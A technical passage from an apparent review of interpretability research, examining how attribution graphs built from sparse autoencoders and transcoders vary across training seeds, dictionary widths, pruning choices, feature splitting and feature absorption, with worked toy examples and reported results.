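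A stream with two dimensions and two features per layer is enough to see how this works. In run B, the features at both layers have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). In run A, they have directions (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0). Each feature reads and writes the same direction, and the block between the layers simply doubles the stream. Run B's graph then has two separate edges of 2. In run A, the first feature overlaps with the second, so all four possible edges appear:

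$$W_B = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 1 \\ 0.8 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1.2 \\ 1.2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A researcher who saw only the two diagrams would probably conclude that they showed different circuits, although each can be derived exactly from the other. One-to-one matching would miss much of this correspondence. It pairs A's second feature with its exact copy in B, and A's first feature with (0, 1), at a cosine of 0.8. The translated graph then has one correct edge of 2 and one edge of 1.28 that should be 2, and it lacks the two edges of 1.2.

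Li scores a translation by the share of the reference graph's squared norm that it reproduces,

$$s = 1 - \frac{\sum_t \|W_t - \hat W_t\|_F^2}{\sum_t \|W_t\|_F^2},$$

where $t$ runs over tokens, $\hat W_t$ is the translated graph and $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ adds up the squares of all entries. A perfect translation scores 1, and an empty graph scores 0. In the example, one-to-one matching scores 0.69 and the sparse maps score 1.

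Real dictionaries are not exact combinations of each other. Let $R_E$ be the part of A's encoders that the map $N$ fails to reproduce, and $R_D$ the part of A's decoders that $M$ fails to reproduce. The error in the translated graph is the sum of $R_E\,J\,D_A$, from the encoders, and $N E_B\,J\,R_D$, from the decoders, so a poor fit of either can by itself make an edge inaccurate.

### The scores

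To build the maps, Li approximated each direction of one run by adding directions from the other run one at a time, using only nonnegative coefficients. The search stopped when the combination reached a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the original direction, or after 32 additions. The scores are averages over all 30 ordered pairs of runs with different seeds, on 1,024 tokens of text that the SAEs had not been trained on.

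| Part of run A's graph | Features of run B in use | Translation | Different seeds | Same initial weights, different data order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features | All | One-to-one matching | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| All features | All | Sparse maps | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Active features | All | Sparse maps | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Active features | Active only | Sparse maps | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Active features | Active only | One-to-one matching | 0.36 | 0.43 |

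Sparse maps recover far more of the whole graph than matching does. Some of that advantage could come from being able to combine up to 32 directions in a stream with only 512 dimensions. To test this, Li repeated the fit after randomly rotating run B's dictionary, which destroys any real correspondence between the runs. The score fell from 0.57 to 0.13, so most of the original score reflects structure that the two runs share.

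The maps are not very sparse, though. The score on the whole graph was 0.25 with one direction per feature, 0.40 with four and 0.52 with sixteen, and it was still rising at 32. A combination of 32 features is little help in telling whether a particular node reappeared. Before the experiment, Li had decided to call the maps sparse only if they represented at least half of the directions to within the tolerance, using a median of at most four directions each. The maps did not meet this standard. Of the decoders, 71% met the tolerance, but they needed a median of five directions, and only 24% of the encoders met the tolerance at all.

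An edge depends on the target's encoder as much as on the source's decoder, and in these SAEs the encoders are much harder to recover from another run. Some feature-matching studies judge reproducibility by decoders alone, which leaves out the less reproducible of the two.

The score rises to 0.85 on the active features, even though many encoders fit poorly. Li doesn't explain the rise, but features that fire often could account for it. They dominate this score because it counts a feature each time it is active, and in GPT-2's SAEs, features that return in nearly every run fire more often than those that don't.

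The last row of the table comes closest to what a researcher would do in practice, which is to trace a prompt with two dictionaries and pair off the active features in the two graphs. In this comparison, only 36% of the squared norm carries over. The best available recombination of B's active features raises this to 47%. Imperfect maps account for 15 of the missing 53 percentage points, and the other 38 are lost only when Li removes B's inactive features.

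Data order has a surprisingly large effect. Two runs with identical initial weights but different data order had about the same loss from removing inactive features as two runs with different initial weights. Even with unrestricted sparse maps, the runs with identical initial weights recovered only 64% of each other's whole graph. The numbers are precise (resampling the tokens and leaving out runs moved the 0.47 by only about 0.01), but they all describe one pair of layers in one model.

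### Features just below the cutoff

In a TopK dictionary, the cutoff is the lowest preactivation among the $k$ features that stay active. If two features with almost equal preactivations fall on opposite sides of the cutoff, only the higher one becomes a node in the graph. A feature's margin, as Li calls it, is how far its preactivation would have to move for the feature to switch between active and inactive.

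In the two-feature example, the cutoff can make two equivalent dictionaries disagree. Let $k = 1$, so that each SAE keeps one feature per token, and let the stream at the first layer be (0.95, 1). Run B's features have preactivations of 0.95 and 1, so it keeps the second. Run A's have 1.37 and 0.95, so it keeps the first. The block doubles everything, so the ranking is the same at the next layer. Run A's graph is then a single edge of 2. This edge is the sum of 0.72 through B's first feature and 1.28 through its second, but B's first feature is inactive, so the translation gives only 1.28. If the stream were (1.05, 1), run B would keep its first feature instead, and the translation would give only 0.72. This small change in the input lowers the score from 0.87 to 0.59 without changing either dictionary or run A's graph.

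To check whether the real loss arises this way, Li put B's inactive features back, starting with those nearest the cutoff. Restoring the nearest tenth recovered 73% of the loss, while restoring a random tenth recovered 11%. For the two runs that differed only in data order, the nearest tenth recovered 76%.

This is good evidence about where the loss is, but "near the cutoff" covers many features. A tenth of the inactive features is about 1,600 at each layer, or fifty times the number of active ones. We should also expect some concentration near the cutoff, because a feature of B that helps to build an active feature of A points in a similar direction and so tends to have a high preactivation on the same token. The experiment establishes that the missing part of the graph mostly involves features that had some support in the stream but fell below the cutoff, rather than features unrelated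 to the token.

Even when two features match closely across runs, one can be above the cutoff and the other below it. When a layer-4 feature had a partner in the other run with a decoder cosine similarity of at least 0.9, the partner was active on the same token 84% of the time. On shuffled tokens the rate fell to 8%, so chance doesn't explain the agreement, but about one such node in six would still be missing from the second graph.

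How much a missing node matters depends on the size of the jump at the cutoff. Under TopK, a feature that crosses the cutoff goes from zero to roughly the cutoff value at once, whereas under plain ReLU its activation grows gradually from zero. In Li's intervention experiments, when switching off one feature changed which features were active at the next layer, the features that had entered or left accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared change in activations on five public TopK pairs, but only 5% on a public ReLU pair. The ReLU SAEs had also been trained on less data and with different code, so the activation function may not explain the whole difference. JumpReLU, which many cross-layer transcoders use, also has a jump, but Li did not measure any JumpReLU dictionaries.

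The cutoff may affect ordinary attribution graphs less than Li's scores suggest. On the public TopK pairs, the cutoff was only 6% to 15% of the largest preactivation on the same token. An ordinary graph multiplies each edge by the source's activation, so the edges out of a borderline feature would usually be small, and pruning would remove many of them. Li's matrices leave out the activation. A score that included it might be considerably higher than 0.47, but Li doesn't report one.

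### What would change with transcoders

The algebra of the translation applies unchanged to per-layer transcoders because the frozen Jacobian between two features is the same for both runs. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), each feature has a separate decoder direction for every layer it writes to, so a single map $M$ works only if the same coefficients on B's features reproduce A's decoder at every one of those layers. Two CLTs could therefore write similar vectors at each layer taken separately and still have graphs that don't translate.

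Error nodes also differ between runs, because each run leaves out a different part of the MLP's output. An early feature influences the output through paths of several edges, whose weights are multiplied together, and Li's scores don't show whether differences between seeds accumulate along these paths or cancel out. They could cancel if the two runs divide the same total differently among intermediate features, as in the two-feature example.

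Li's SAEs were trained on 200 million activations, a fortieth of what Paulo and Belrose used, and the share of features that matched between seeds grew with training. Longer training might improve the graph scores too, but this is unknown because Li fitted the maps only at the end of training.

### How much graphs vary when the dictionary stays fixed

Graphs also change when researchers keep the dictionary and make different choices in the analysis. Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, measured this with public transcoders for two small language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. For each prompt Parekh built one attribution graph and pruned it under nine combinations of thresholds for nodes and edges. The measure of agreement is the Jaccard overlap,

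$$J(E_1, E_2) = \frac{|E_1 \cap E_2|}{|E_1 \cup E_2|},$$

the number of edges in both pruned graphs divided by the number in at least one. The average over pairs of settings was 0.33 for Gemma, on 50 prompts, and 0.35 for Llama, on 20. For two graphs of equal size, an overlap of a third means that each shares half of its edges with the other.

Parekh chose settings that would differ from one another. Some kept few nodes but many edges, and others kept many nodes but few edges, because if one setting's edges always contained another's, the edges common to all settings would just be those of the strictest one. The settings that two researchers would normally choose might overlap more. The edges that differed between settings were also mostly weak. Only about one in forty of the edges that survived at least one setting survived all nine, but those edges held 81% of the total absolute edge weight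 in Gemma's graphs and 89% in Llama's. All the prompts were short factual completions, such as capitals and arithmetic.

These numbers are not directly comparable with Li's, because Jaccard overlap counts every edge equally and Li's score gives large edges more weight. They could still serve as a baseline for a future study of retrained transcoders. If the pruned graphs from two seeds had an overlap of a third, a researcher would need to know how much of the disagreement came from the pruning before attributing it to the dictionaries.

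The choice of examples has a similar effect on circuits that summarise many prompts. *CircuitSteer* (2026) kept the SAEs for Gemma-2-2B fixed and drew a new sample of the contrasting texts used to find a circuit. The edges of the original and new circuits overlapped by 0.77 on one task and 0.58 on another. The steering vectors computed from those circuits, which push the model towards or away from a behaviour, had cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97. The vectors are more stable partly because each one averages the decoder directions of the circuit's features, and the edges connecting those features hardly affect the average.

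Circuits found without a dictionary also vary. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) searched for circuits made of the components of GPT-2 and two Llama models. The circuits they found changed substantially when they resampled the prompts or altered the search settings. Part of the variation comes from the model, since each edge's causal effect still differed a great deal between prompts of the same kind when they computed it exactly on one GPT-2 task.

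A coarser comparison can make circuits look more stable than they are. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to choose the next step of short logical proofs and compared circuits between a dense model and one with 75% of its weights fixed at zero. These circuits consist of model components, and the two models were trained separately, so some of the differences may be real. Groups of connections had low overlap, sometimes close to chance. The sets of the ten most important attention heads overlapped much more, and the paper's July 2026 abstract listed them among the stable summaries. The revised version qualifies this because many heads had tied scores, and a fixed tie-breaking rule can select the same heads in both models whatever those heads do. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell sharply.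 The ranking of training conditions by circuit size held up when they repeated the extraction, but it doesn't identify any step of the computation.

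## Widening the dictionary: feature splitting and the grain of a circuit

Widening a dictionary adds features, which training can use in two ways. Some represent things that the smaller dictionary left out. Others are narrower features that together replace a broad one, which researchers call feature splitting. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes an early example from SAEs. A small dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. A larger dictionary had three, for letters, digits and encoded text. In an attribution graph, splitting changes the grain of the circuit, meaning how much of the computation each node covers.

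### Why the training loss favours narrow features

To see where the incentive comes from, suppose an MLP writes the vector $4c + 3f$ on every token that names a city. The direction $c$ is the same for all cities, and $f$ depends on the city's country. There are four equally common countries, and $c$ and the four possible values of $f$ are perpendicular unit vectors.

A dictionary with only one feature for cities gets the lowest error by writing the average of the four outputs, which misses most of the country part. With more features, the error can fall to zero in two ways. The dictionary can have a general city feature plus one feature per country, so that two features fire on each city name, with activations 4 and 3. Or it can have a separate feature for each country's cities, which writes all of $4c + 3f$ by itself with activation 5. The last column uses the loss function from Dunefsky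 and colleagues with $\lambda = 0.1$.

| Features for cities | Number needed | Active per city name | Squared error | Total activation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One "city" feature | 1 | 1 | 6.75 | 4.27 | 7.18 |
| "City" plus four countries | 5 | 2 | 0 | 7 | 0.70 |
| "French city", "Japanese city" and so on | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0.50 |

Most of the gain comes from the smaller error. The drop from 0.70 to 0.50 comes from sparsity alone and also eliminates the general city feature. TopK creates a similar incentive, because using one feature instead of two frees one of the $k$ places for another feature.

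The incentive exists even when nothing in the model links the combined properties. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with coloured shapes. Six features are enough to represent three colours and three shapes, but then two must fire on a blue square, one for blue and one for square. A dictionary with nine features can have one for each combination, so only one fires.

### Tracing one prompt at two widths

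Suppose the model completes "The mayor of Lyon speaks" with "French". If the larger dictionary's French-city feature is the only city feature that fires on "Lyon", the graph can keep its shape. A later feature on the same token that reads the direction $c$ receives an edge of 4 with either dictionary, and only the node's label becomes narrower. A later feature that reads the French direction $f$ receives 0.75 from the broad city feature and 2.25 from the error node with the smaller dictionary, but all 3 from the French-city feature with the larger one. This moves influence from an error node to a feature, which raises the graph's replacement score.

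The graph changes more if several narrow features fire together. Suppose an even larger dictionary has five features that fire on "Lyon": one each for French cities, large cities, river ports, places in sports reports and places in addresses. The table gives each node's share of the total influence on the output, again with invented numbers.

| Node | Small dictionary | Large dictionary |
|---|---|---|
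| City features | 0.30 | 0.12, 0.08, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02 |
| "Say a language" | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Speaks" | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| "Mayor" | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| "Name of a person" | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Suppose a researcher prunes both graphs with the default threshold of Ameisen and colleagues, keeping the most influential nodes until they account for 80% of the total influence. With the small dictionary, the pruned graph contains "city", "say a language" and "speaks". With the large one, it contains "say a language", "speaks", "mayor" and the strongest of the five city features. That feature has an influence of only 0.12, out of 0.30 for all five. The researcher would probably conclude that the mayor matters more than the city, although the five city features together have the same influence as the single "city" feature in the small dictionary.

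Splitting also makes graphs of related prompts look less alike. If "Osaka" replaces "Lyon" in the prompt, the answer becomes "Japanese". The small dictionary gives the same three nodes for both prompts, an overlap of 1. If the city feature splits by country, the two graphs share two of four distinct nodes, an overlap of 0.5. If "say a language" also splits, into European and Asian languages, they share one of five, an overlap of 0.2. An edge is even less likely than a node to appear in both graphs, since both of the nodes it connects must appear in both.

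Something similar happens in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, as a true "say during" feature would be. But each feature fired on only some of the prompts, and features appeared to become less general as the CLT grew. Twelve prompts for one word are a small sample, but this test used CLTs, whereas much of the other evidence on splitting comes from SAEs.

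### What improves with width

Zhuo and colleagues measured the gain in reconstruction separately from other changes. They trained CLTs with between 8,192 and 32,768 features per layer on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open language model, always with an L0 of 10 per layer. With $m$ for the width, they found

$$\text{FVU} \propto m^{-0.16}.$$

Doubling the width cuts the error by about 11% ($2^{-0.16} \approx 0.89$). Doubling the number of active features at the largest width cut it by about 9%, but that also doubles the number of feature nodes in the unpruned graph. Halving the error would take a dictionary about 76 times as wide, if the power law holds that far, which a fourfold range of widths is too narrow to establish. In the SAEs that Leask and colleagues trained on GPT-2, error fell at a similar rate, about 9% per doubling of width, from 1.63 at 6,144 features to 1.14 at 98,304, with L0 almost constant.

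Better reconstruction does not necessarily produce a better graph, and Zhuo and colleagues scored graphs at only one width. Ameisen and colleagues scored them at several, from 300,000 total features to their 10-million-feature CLT. Average replacement and completeness scores rose substantially with size, though with diminishing returns. Switching from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders made a bigger difference. Features in larger CLTs also scored better on automated interpretability tests.

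Zhuo and colleagues object that this comparison can't isolate width, because L0 changes with dictionary size under JumpReLU. That seems a minor problem here, since L0 stayed roughly constant on the 18-layer model and fell along with the error on Haiku, so extra active features cannot explain the improvement. Training time is a more serious confounder. Ameisen and colleagues increased training steps almost in proportion to the number of features, so their largest CLTs were also trained the longest.

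Faithfulness did not improve in the same way. In Ameisen and colleagues' disturbance test, the changes in the local replacement model matched the direction of the changes in the original model about equally well at most dictionary sizes, and slightly less well at the largest. The sizes of the changes differed more with larger dictionaries, which may be partly because normalisation was frozen. A wider dictionary can therefore reduce what the error nodes have to account for without matching the model's steps more closely. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, similarly warn that an SAE can score well on standard evaluations while splitting one feature of the network into several.

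Because the model's neurons stay the same as the dictionary widens, they can be used to check what the extra features add. Shabalin and Piotrowski counted how many neurons in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B had at least one closely matching feature in their TopK transcoders. The share rose from 78% with 32,000 features to 93% with 256,000, then stayed flat up to 1 million. Short training of the widest dictionary may partly explain this plateau, as it may the falling share of features that return.

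The neurons do not appear to split much. In a public 262,000-feature transcoder for the same model, the median matched neuron had two matching features. A neuron in this model can have positive or negative activations, while a transcoder feature can only be positive, so the two features usually cover one sign each. A second feature for the same sign appears only occasionally. In the researchers' own transcoders, the number of neuron features fell from 14,200 to 11,500 when the width grew from 256,000 to 1 million.

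Shabalin and Piotrowski write that feature splitting does not appear in their transcoders by default, although some changes to the training can induce it. This is hard to reconcile with the "during" test unless splitting depends on the type of transcoder, the training or the kind of feature. The neuron counts can't resolve the discrepancy, because they describe a small part of the dictionary and don't show whether the remaining features split.

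### Whether any width gives the right units

Leask and colleagues argue that researchers can't find indivisible features by widening the dictionary until features stop splitting. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique (there is no alternative set), complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They tested completeness and atomicity on SAEs of eight widths, from 768 to 98,304, trained on GPT-2's residual stream.

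To test completeness, they inserted features from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. If an inserted feature had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every existing feature, the error usually fell, so the feature added information the smaller SAE lacked. If its similarity to an existing feature was higher, the error usually rose, because the reconstruction now included the same information twice. The invented French-city feature would be in the second group, since its similarity to the broad city feature is 0.85.

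Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no match in the smallest with a similarity above 0.7. Adding all of them to the smallest SAE reduced its error by almost 10%. One of them fired on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts had a similarity of about 0.3. When the two SAEs were the same size, 94% of features had a match. The smaller dictionaries were therefore incomplete, since ordinary variation between SAEs doesn't explain so many unmatched features.

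To test whether SAE features are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, which reconstructs the decoder directions of another SAE as combinations of a smaller set of directions. Their meta-SAE had 2,304 features and used about four of them to reconstruct each decoder direction of an SAE with 49,152 features. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into features for science, famous people, German things and words that begin with a capital E, among others. In a check on 1,000 features, the language model GPT-4o-mini was given only descriptions of a feature's parts and picked the correct feature from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

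This is good evidence that many narrow features overlap with interpretable broader ones, but weaker evidence that the broader ones are the true units. The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, leaving much of what distinguishes the narrow features unexplained. Its features also closely resembled those of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 features, and a dictionary of that width still misses information. The researchers also chose the number of parts, and a wider meta-SAE might divide the Einstein feature differently. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist. They recommend trying several widths for a given task, and the best width depended on the dataset when they tested how well a single feature detects a known property.

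The case against atomicity may also be weaker for transcoders. An SAE has to reconstruct a vector, and if that vector is just the sum of a blue part and a square part, a blue-square feature is only a shorter way to write it. But a transcoder has to reproduce the output of a nonlinear layer, whose response to a blue square can differ from the sum of its responses to blue things and to squares. A narrow feature may then correspond to something the MLP computes. We can't tell which is the case from the decoder directions alone, and Leask and colleagues didn't run either experiment on transcoders.

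### Grouping narrow features into supernodes

Researchers who use attribution graphs can deal with feature splitting by grouping related features and interpreting each group as one node, which Ameisen and colleagues call a supernode. If they can do this, they don't need a canonical dictionary. For example, in a prompt with a made-up acronym, three features responded to the word "Digital" in different spellings and contexts. Ameisen and colleagues grouped them because only the word's first letter mattered for the acronym and all three had positive edges to the same later nodes.

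Their formula for the edge from a group $S$ to a group $T$ suits this purpose. In terms of the normalised weights $\hat A$, the edge is

$$\hat A_{S\to T} = \frac{\sum_{t \in T} w_t \sum_{s \in S} \hat A_{t,s}}{\sum_{t \in T} w_t},$$

where $w_t$ is the share of $t$'s input that comes from outside its own group. The formula adds over sources and averages over targets. If a city feature supplied 0.4 of a later feature's input and five narrower features now supply the same 0.4 between them, the edge from the group is still 0.4. Splitting a target doesn't change the edge either, as long as the new features have similar inputs.

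Grouping works only if the group is complete, but pruning usually comes first and can remove some of its members. In the invented "Lyon" graph, default pruning leaves one city feature out of five, so grouping afterwards recovers 0.12 of the original 0.30. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) prunes more gently before it forms groups, typically 30 to 50 per circuit, keeping the top features until they account for 95% of the cumulative influence. At that threshold, three of the five city features would survive, and grouping them would recover 0.25. Grouping before pruning would avoid the loss, but a researcher would have to sort through far more features.

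The number of features in a group also affects intervention tests. In the acronym prompt, the group "say D_" had six features and "say _A" had one. Reversing the sign of the "say _A" feature hardly changed the output, and Ameisen and colleagues needed an intervention five times as strong to see an effect. They attribute this partly to the group's small size and partly to the fact that it acts indirectly.

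Deciding which features belong together is harder than adding up their edges. Ameisen and colleagues grouped features by hand, based on what mattered for the mechanism they wanted to describe, because no automatic method they tried covered every case. A French-city feature could belong with other cities in one analysis and with French words in another. *ADAG* (2026) automates the grouping by comparing where features get their input and what they affect within each context. That should work well for narrow features that fire together. But to see that the "Lyon" and "Osaka" graphs use the same mechanism, a researcher would need to group the French-city and Japanese-city features, which would rarely fire on the same prompt.

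A small dictionary might show "blue" and "square" as two nodes with separate routes to the output, while a larger one could have a single "blue square" node with the edges of both. Grouping nodes can't separate those edges again. A meta-SAE could split the node's decoder into a blue part and a square part, which would also split its outgoing edges. The incoming edges would stay combined because they depend on the encoder, which this kind of meta-SAE doesn't split.

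A direct test of supernodes would trace the same prompts with dictionaries of several widths and compare the groups. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) provides the closest evidence, though it compares transcoder features with the model's own neurons, which is a larger change of units. On 100 graphs for questions about state capitals, its automatic method grouped 60% of the transcoder features but only 22% of the neurons, even though the neuron graphs had more than three times as many nodes. For the prompt "The capital of the state containing Burlington is", the transcoder graph had a group for Vermont, the intermediate step towards the answer Montpelier, but the neuron graph did not. Neurons differ from transcoder features in more than grain, so two widths of one transcoder might agree much better than this. Still, the same grouping method gave two different accounts of how the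 model reached Montpelier, so supernodes do not by themselves make a circuit independent of the units used to build it.

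## Feature absorption and the edges it removes

When a broad feature splits, it disappears from the larger dictionary. Sometimes a broad feature survives instead, but stops firing on some of the cases its label covers because a narrower feature has taken over its role there. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) named this "feature absorption". An attribution graph for one of those cases is missing the broad feature and all its edges.

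### The first-letter test

To show that a feature fails to fire when it should, researchers need a property whose true value they know for every input. Chanin and colleagues chose the first letter of a word. They gave the language model Gemma-2-2B a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word to complete. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that finds one direction per letter, on the residual stream at the new word. They then searched public SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 features for individual features that also identified the first letter.

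One SAE at layer 3 had a feature that seemed to mean "starts with S". It fired on most S-words but not on "short", although the probe classified "short" correctly and the model could spell it. Another feature, which responds to variants of the word "short", fired instead. Its decoder had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's S direction, about a fifth of the main feature's, but it was about five times as active, so it added roughly as much of the S direction to the residual stream as the main feature would have.

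Chanin and colleagues found that switching off the "short" feature reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than switching off any other feature. After they removed the S direction from the feature's decoder, switching the feature off had no significant effect. The model was therefore using the S direction inside the "short" feature, not just some other fact about the word.

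To count such cases, they selected the main features for each letter. They allowed more than one if each addition clearly improved detection, so that an ordinary split into capital "L" and small "l" would not count as absorption. They then collected the words on which all the main features were inactive but the probe was right, and estimated the effect of switching off each active feature. A word counts as absorbed if the feature with the largest effect points at least slightly along the probe direction (a cosine above 0.025) and its effect exceeds the second-largest by at least 1.0 logit. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number the probe classifies correctly.

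This count is conservative because it misses words on which several features share the letter direction and words on which the main feature still fires weakly. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then attention has copied the letter to the end of the prompt. SAEBench, a public set of tests for SAEs, therefore measures each feature's contribution along the probe direction instead of switching features off. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes SAEBench's method as more consistent across layers.

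Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and the rate rose with width and sparsity. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports the same pattern. TopK SAEs with 65,000 features absorbed 22% to 32% of words at an L0 of 20 to 40, while no TopK SAE with an L0 of 160 or more exceeded 2.4%. ReLU SAEs reached at most 7.8%, but this is not necessarily a good sign, because the sparsest of them had no proper letter feature to absorb. Their main features fired on only 9% to 70% of a letter's words, and no other feature took over the rest.

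All these rates come from SAEs. Transcoders for attribution graphs are often sparser. The CLTs of Zhuo and colleagues, for example, have an L0 of 10 per layer. If the SAE trend holds for transcoders, these dictionaries are in the range where absorption is most common. The comparison is rough, though, because an MLP's output contains less than the whole residual stream and may need fewer features.

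### Why a silent general feature costs less

Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption lowers the training loss in a simple case. Let $f_1$ be the direction of a general property ("starts with S") and $f_2$ that of a specific one ("is the word *short*"). Both have length 1, they are perpendicular, and $f_2$ never occurs without $f_1$. The SAE has one feature for each, and a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption:

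$$e_1 = f_1 - \delta f_2, \quad e_2 = f_2, \qquad d_1 = f_1, \quad d_2 = f_2 + \delta f_1 .$$

On any other S-word the stream is $f_1$, so the general feature has activation 1 and the specific one 0. On "short" the stream is $f_1 + f_2$. The general feature's activation is then $1-\delta$ and the specific one's is 1, which gives the reconstruction

$$(1-\delta)f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2 .$$

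The reconstruction is exact for every $\delta$, so only the sparsity penalty can distinguish between them. If $p_{10}$ is the probability of the general property alone and $p_{11}$ the probability of both together, the expected total activation is

$$p_{10} + p_{11}(2-\delta).$$

This falls steadily as $\delta$ rises. In the toy dataset, the general property was present in 25% of inputs and the specific one in 5%, so $p_{10} = 0.20$ and $p_{11} = 0.05$. Without absorption, an average of 0.30 of the two features are active per input. With full absorption, the average is 0.25, because only one fires on "short". TopK rewards absorption for the same reason it rewards splitting.

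The proof assumes that the specific feature's decoder can grow longer than 1. If training fixes all decoders at length 1, the specific feature needs an activation of $\sqrt{2}$. Absorption then still reduces the sparsity penalty, but by about 0.59 on each absorbed word instead of 1.

The same argument applies to transcoders. Suppose the MLP responds to $f_1$ by writing $g_1$ and to $f_2$ by writing $g_2$. With decoders $g_1$ and $g_2 + \delta g_1$, the activations are the same as before and the output is exact for every $\delta$. The argument requires only that the MLP at that layer writes something for the general property.

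Real features vary in strength, so absorption can be partial. When Chanin and colleagues let the general property's strength vary in the toy dataset, the general feature still fired alongside the specific one, but with an activation of 0.22 instead of 1. When the strength dropped to 0.75, the general feature did not fire. A weaker version of the pattern also appeared when the specific property occurred without the general one 5% of the time. In a graph, partial absorption would leave the general node with much smaller outgoing edges, and pruning might then remove the node.

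Not everyone uses the term in this sense. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for almost the reverse, a dictionary that keeps one shared direction for a family of concepts and loses the separate members. With a penalty $\lambda$ per active feature, they show that the shared direction is cheaper if

$$\lambda \ge \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1},$$

where $k$ is the number of family members present at once and $\alpha$ is the size of what distinguishes them. A token in the first-letter task is only one word, so $k = 1$ and the shared direction never wins. Their results therefore say little about silent letter features.

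### Tracing an absorbed and an unabsorbed word

Suppose a transcoder has a "starts with S" feature and a "short" feature, but none for the word "sand". Later in the model, a "say S" feature at the end of the prompt reads the direction $g_1$ through an attention head, and a "length" feature on "sand" reads $g_2$. The table shows the edges into these two later features, with invented weights.

| Word | Dictionary | Into "say S" | Into "length" |
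|---|---|---|---|
| "sand" | With or without absorption | 0.8 from "starts with S" | None |
| "short" | Without absorption | 0.8 from "starts with S" | 0.6 from "short" |
| "short" | With absorption | 0.8 from "short" | 0.6 from "short" |

Without absorption, "sand" and "short" share a route to the answer. With absorption, the graph for "short" loses the "starts with S" node and its edges, and the "short" node takes on that node's effect on "say S". A researcher comparing this graph with the one for "sand" would probably conclude that the model applies a general rule to "sand" but has memorised the answer for "short". The language model is the same in both rows for "short", and it sends the same signal to "say S".

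The model receives most common words as single tokens, so it must have learned their first letters more or less word by word. The lookup interpretation is right about this part of spelling but wrong about what happens next. The model puts the result in a direction that all S-words share, and later layers read that direction.

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a small model trained on children's stories. One feature in a 300-feature SAE fired on "she", "her", "girl" and girls' names. In a 1,000-feature SAE, the corresponding feature no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own feature. If a transcoder had the same gap, a graph for a sentence about Lily could link her name straight to "say *her*" without going through the general female feature, as if the model had memorised one character's pronoun.

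Absorption is hard to notice from the graph alone. It creates no reconstruction error in this example, so the replacement and completeness scores don't change. The general feature is inactive and has no node, so the graph can't show that the "short" pattern cancelled its input. Grouping features into supernodes doesn't restore the general feature, because it has no node to group.

An intervention would seem to confirm the lookup interpretation, since switching off the "short" feature would remove the model's preference for S. To find the problem, a researcher would have to suspect which general direction is involved and remove it from the specific feature before switching that feature off, as Chanin and colleagues did. A low cosine similarity between the two decoders doesn't rule out absorption, since the similarity for "short" was only 0.12.

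### Training general features to stay active

Matryoshka training, named after Russian nesting dolls, changes the loss so that absorption no longer pays. Bussmann and colleagues put the features in a fixed order and choose a series of sizes $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n$, where the last is the whole dictionary. The first $m_i$ features must reconstruct the input by themselves for every $i$, so the reconstruction loss is

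$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \|x - \hat x_{m_i}\|^2 ,$$

where $\hat x_{m_i}$ uses only the first $m_i$ features.

Suppose the earlier example has two nested dictionaries, with the general feature in the smaller one and "short" only in the full one. On the word "short", the smaller dictionary reconstructs $f_1 + f_2$ as $(1-\delta)f_1$, with a squared error of $1 + \delta^2$. Absorption now adds $\delta^2$ to the error and reduces the sparsity penalty by $\lambda\delta$. The loss is lowest at $\delta = \lambda/2$, which is only 0.05 for $\lambda = 0.1$, whereas in ordinary training it is lowest at $\delta = 1$. If both features end up in the smaller dictionary, however, it can reconstruct the word exactly, and full absorption again gives the lowest loss.

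In a toy hierarchy that Bussmann and colleagues built, an ordinary SAE's general feature was inactive whenever one of its specific features fired, while a Matryoshka SAE's general feature stayed active. Matryoshka SAEs for Gemma-2-2B also had much lower absorption than other types of SAE at an L0 of 40.

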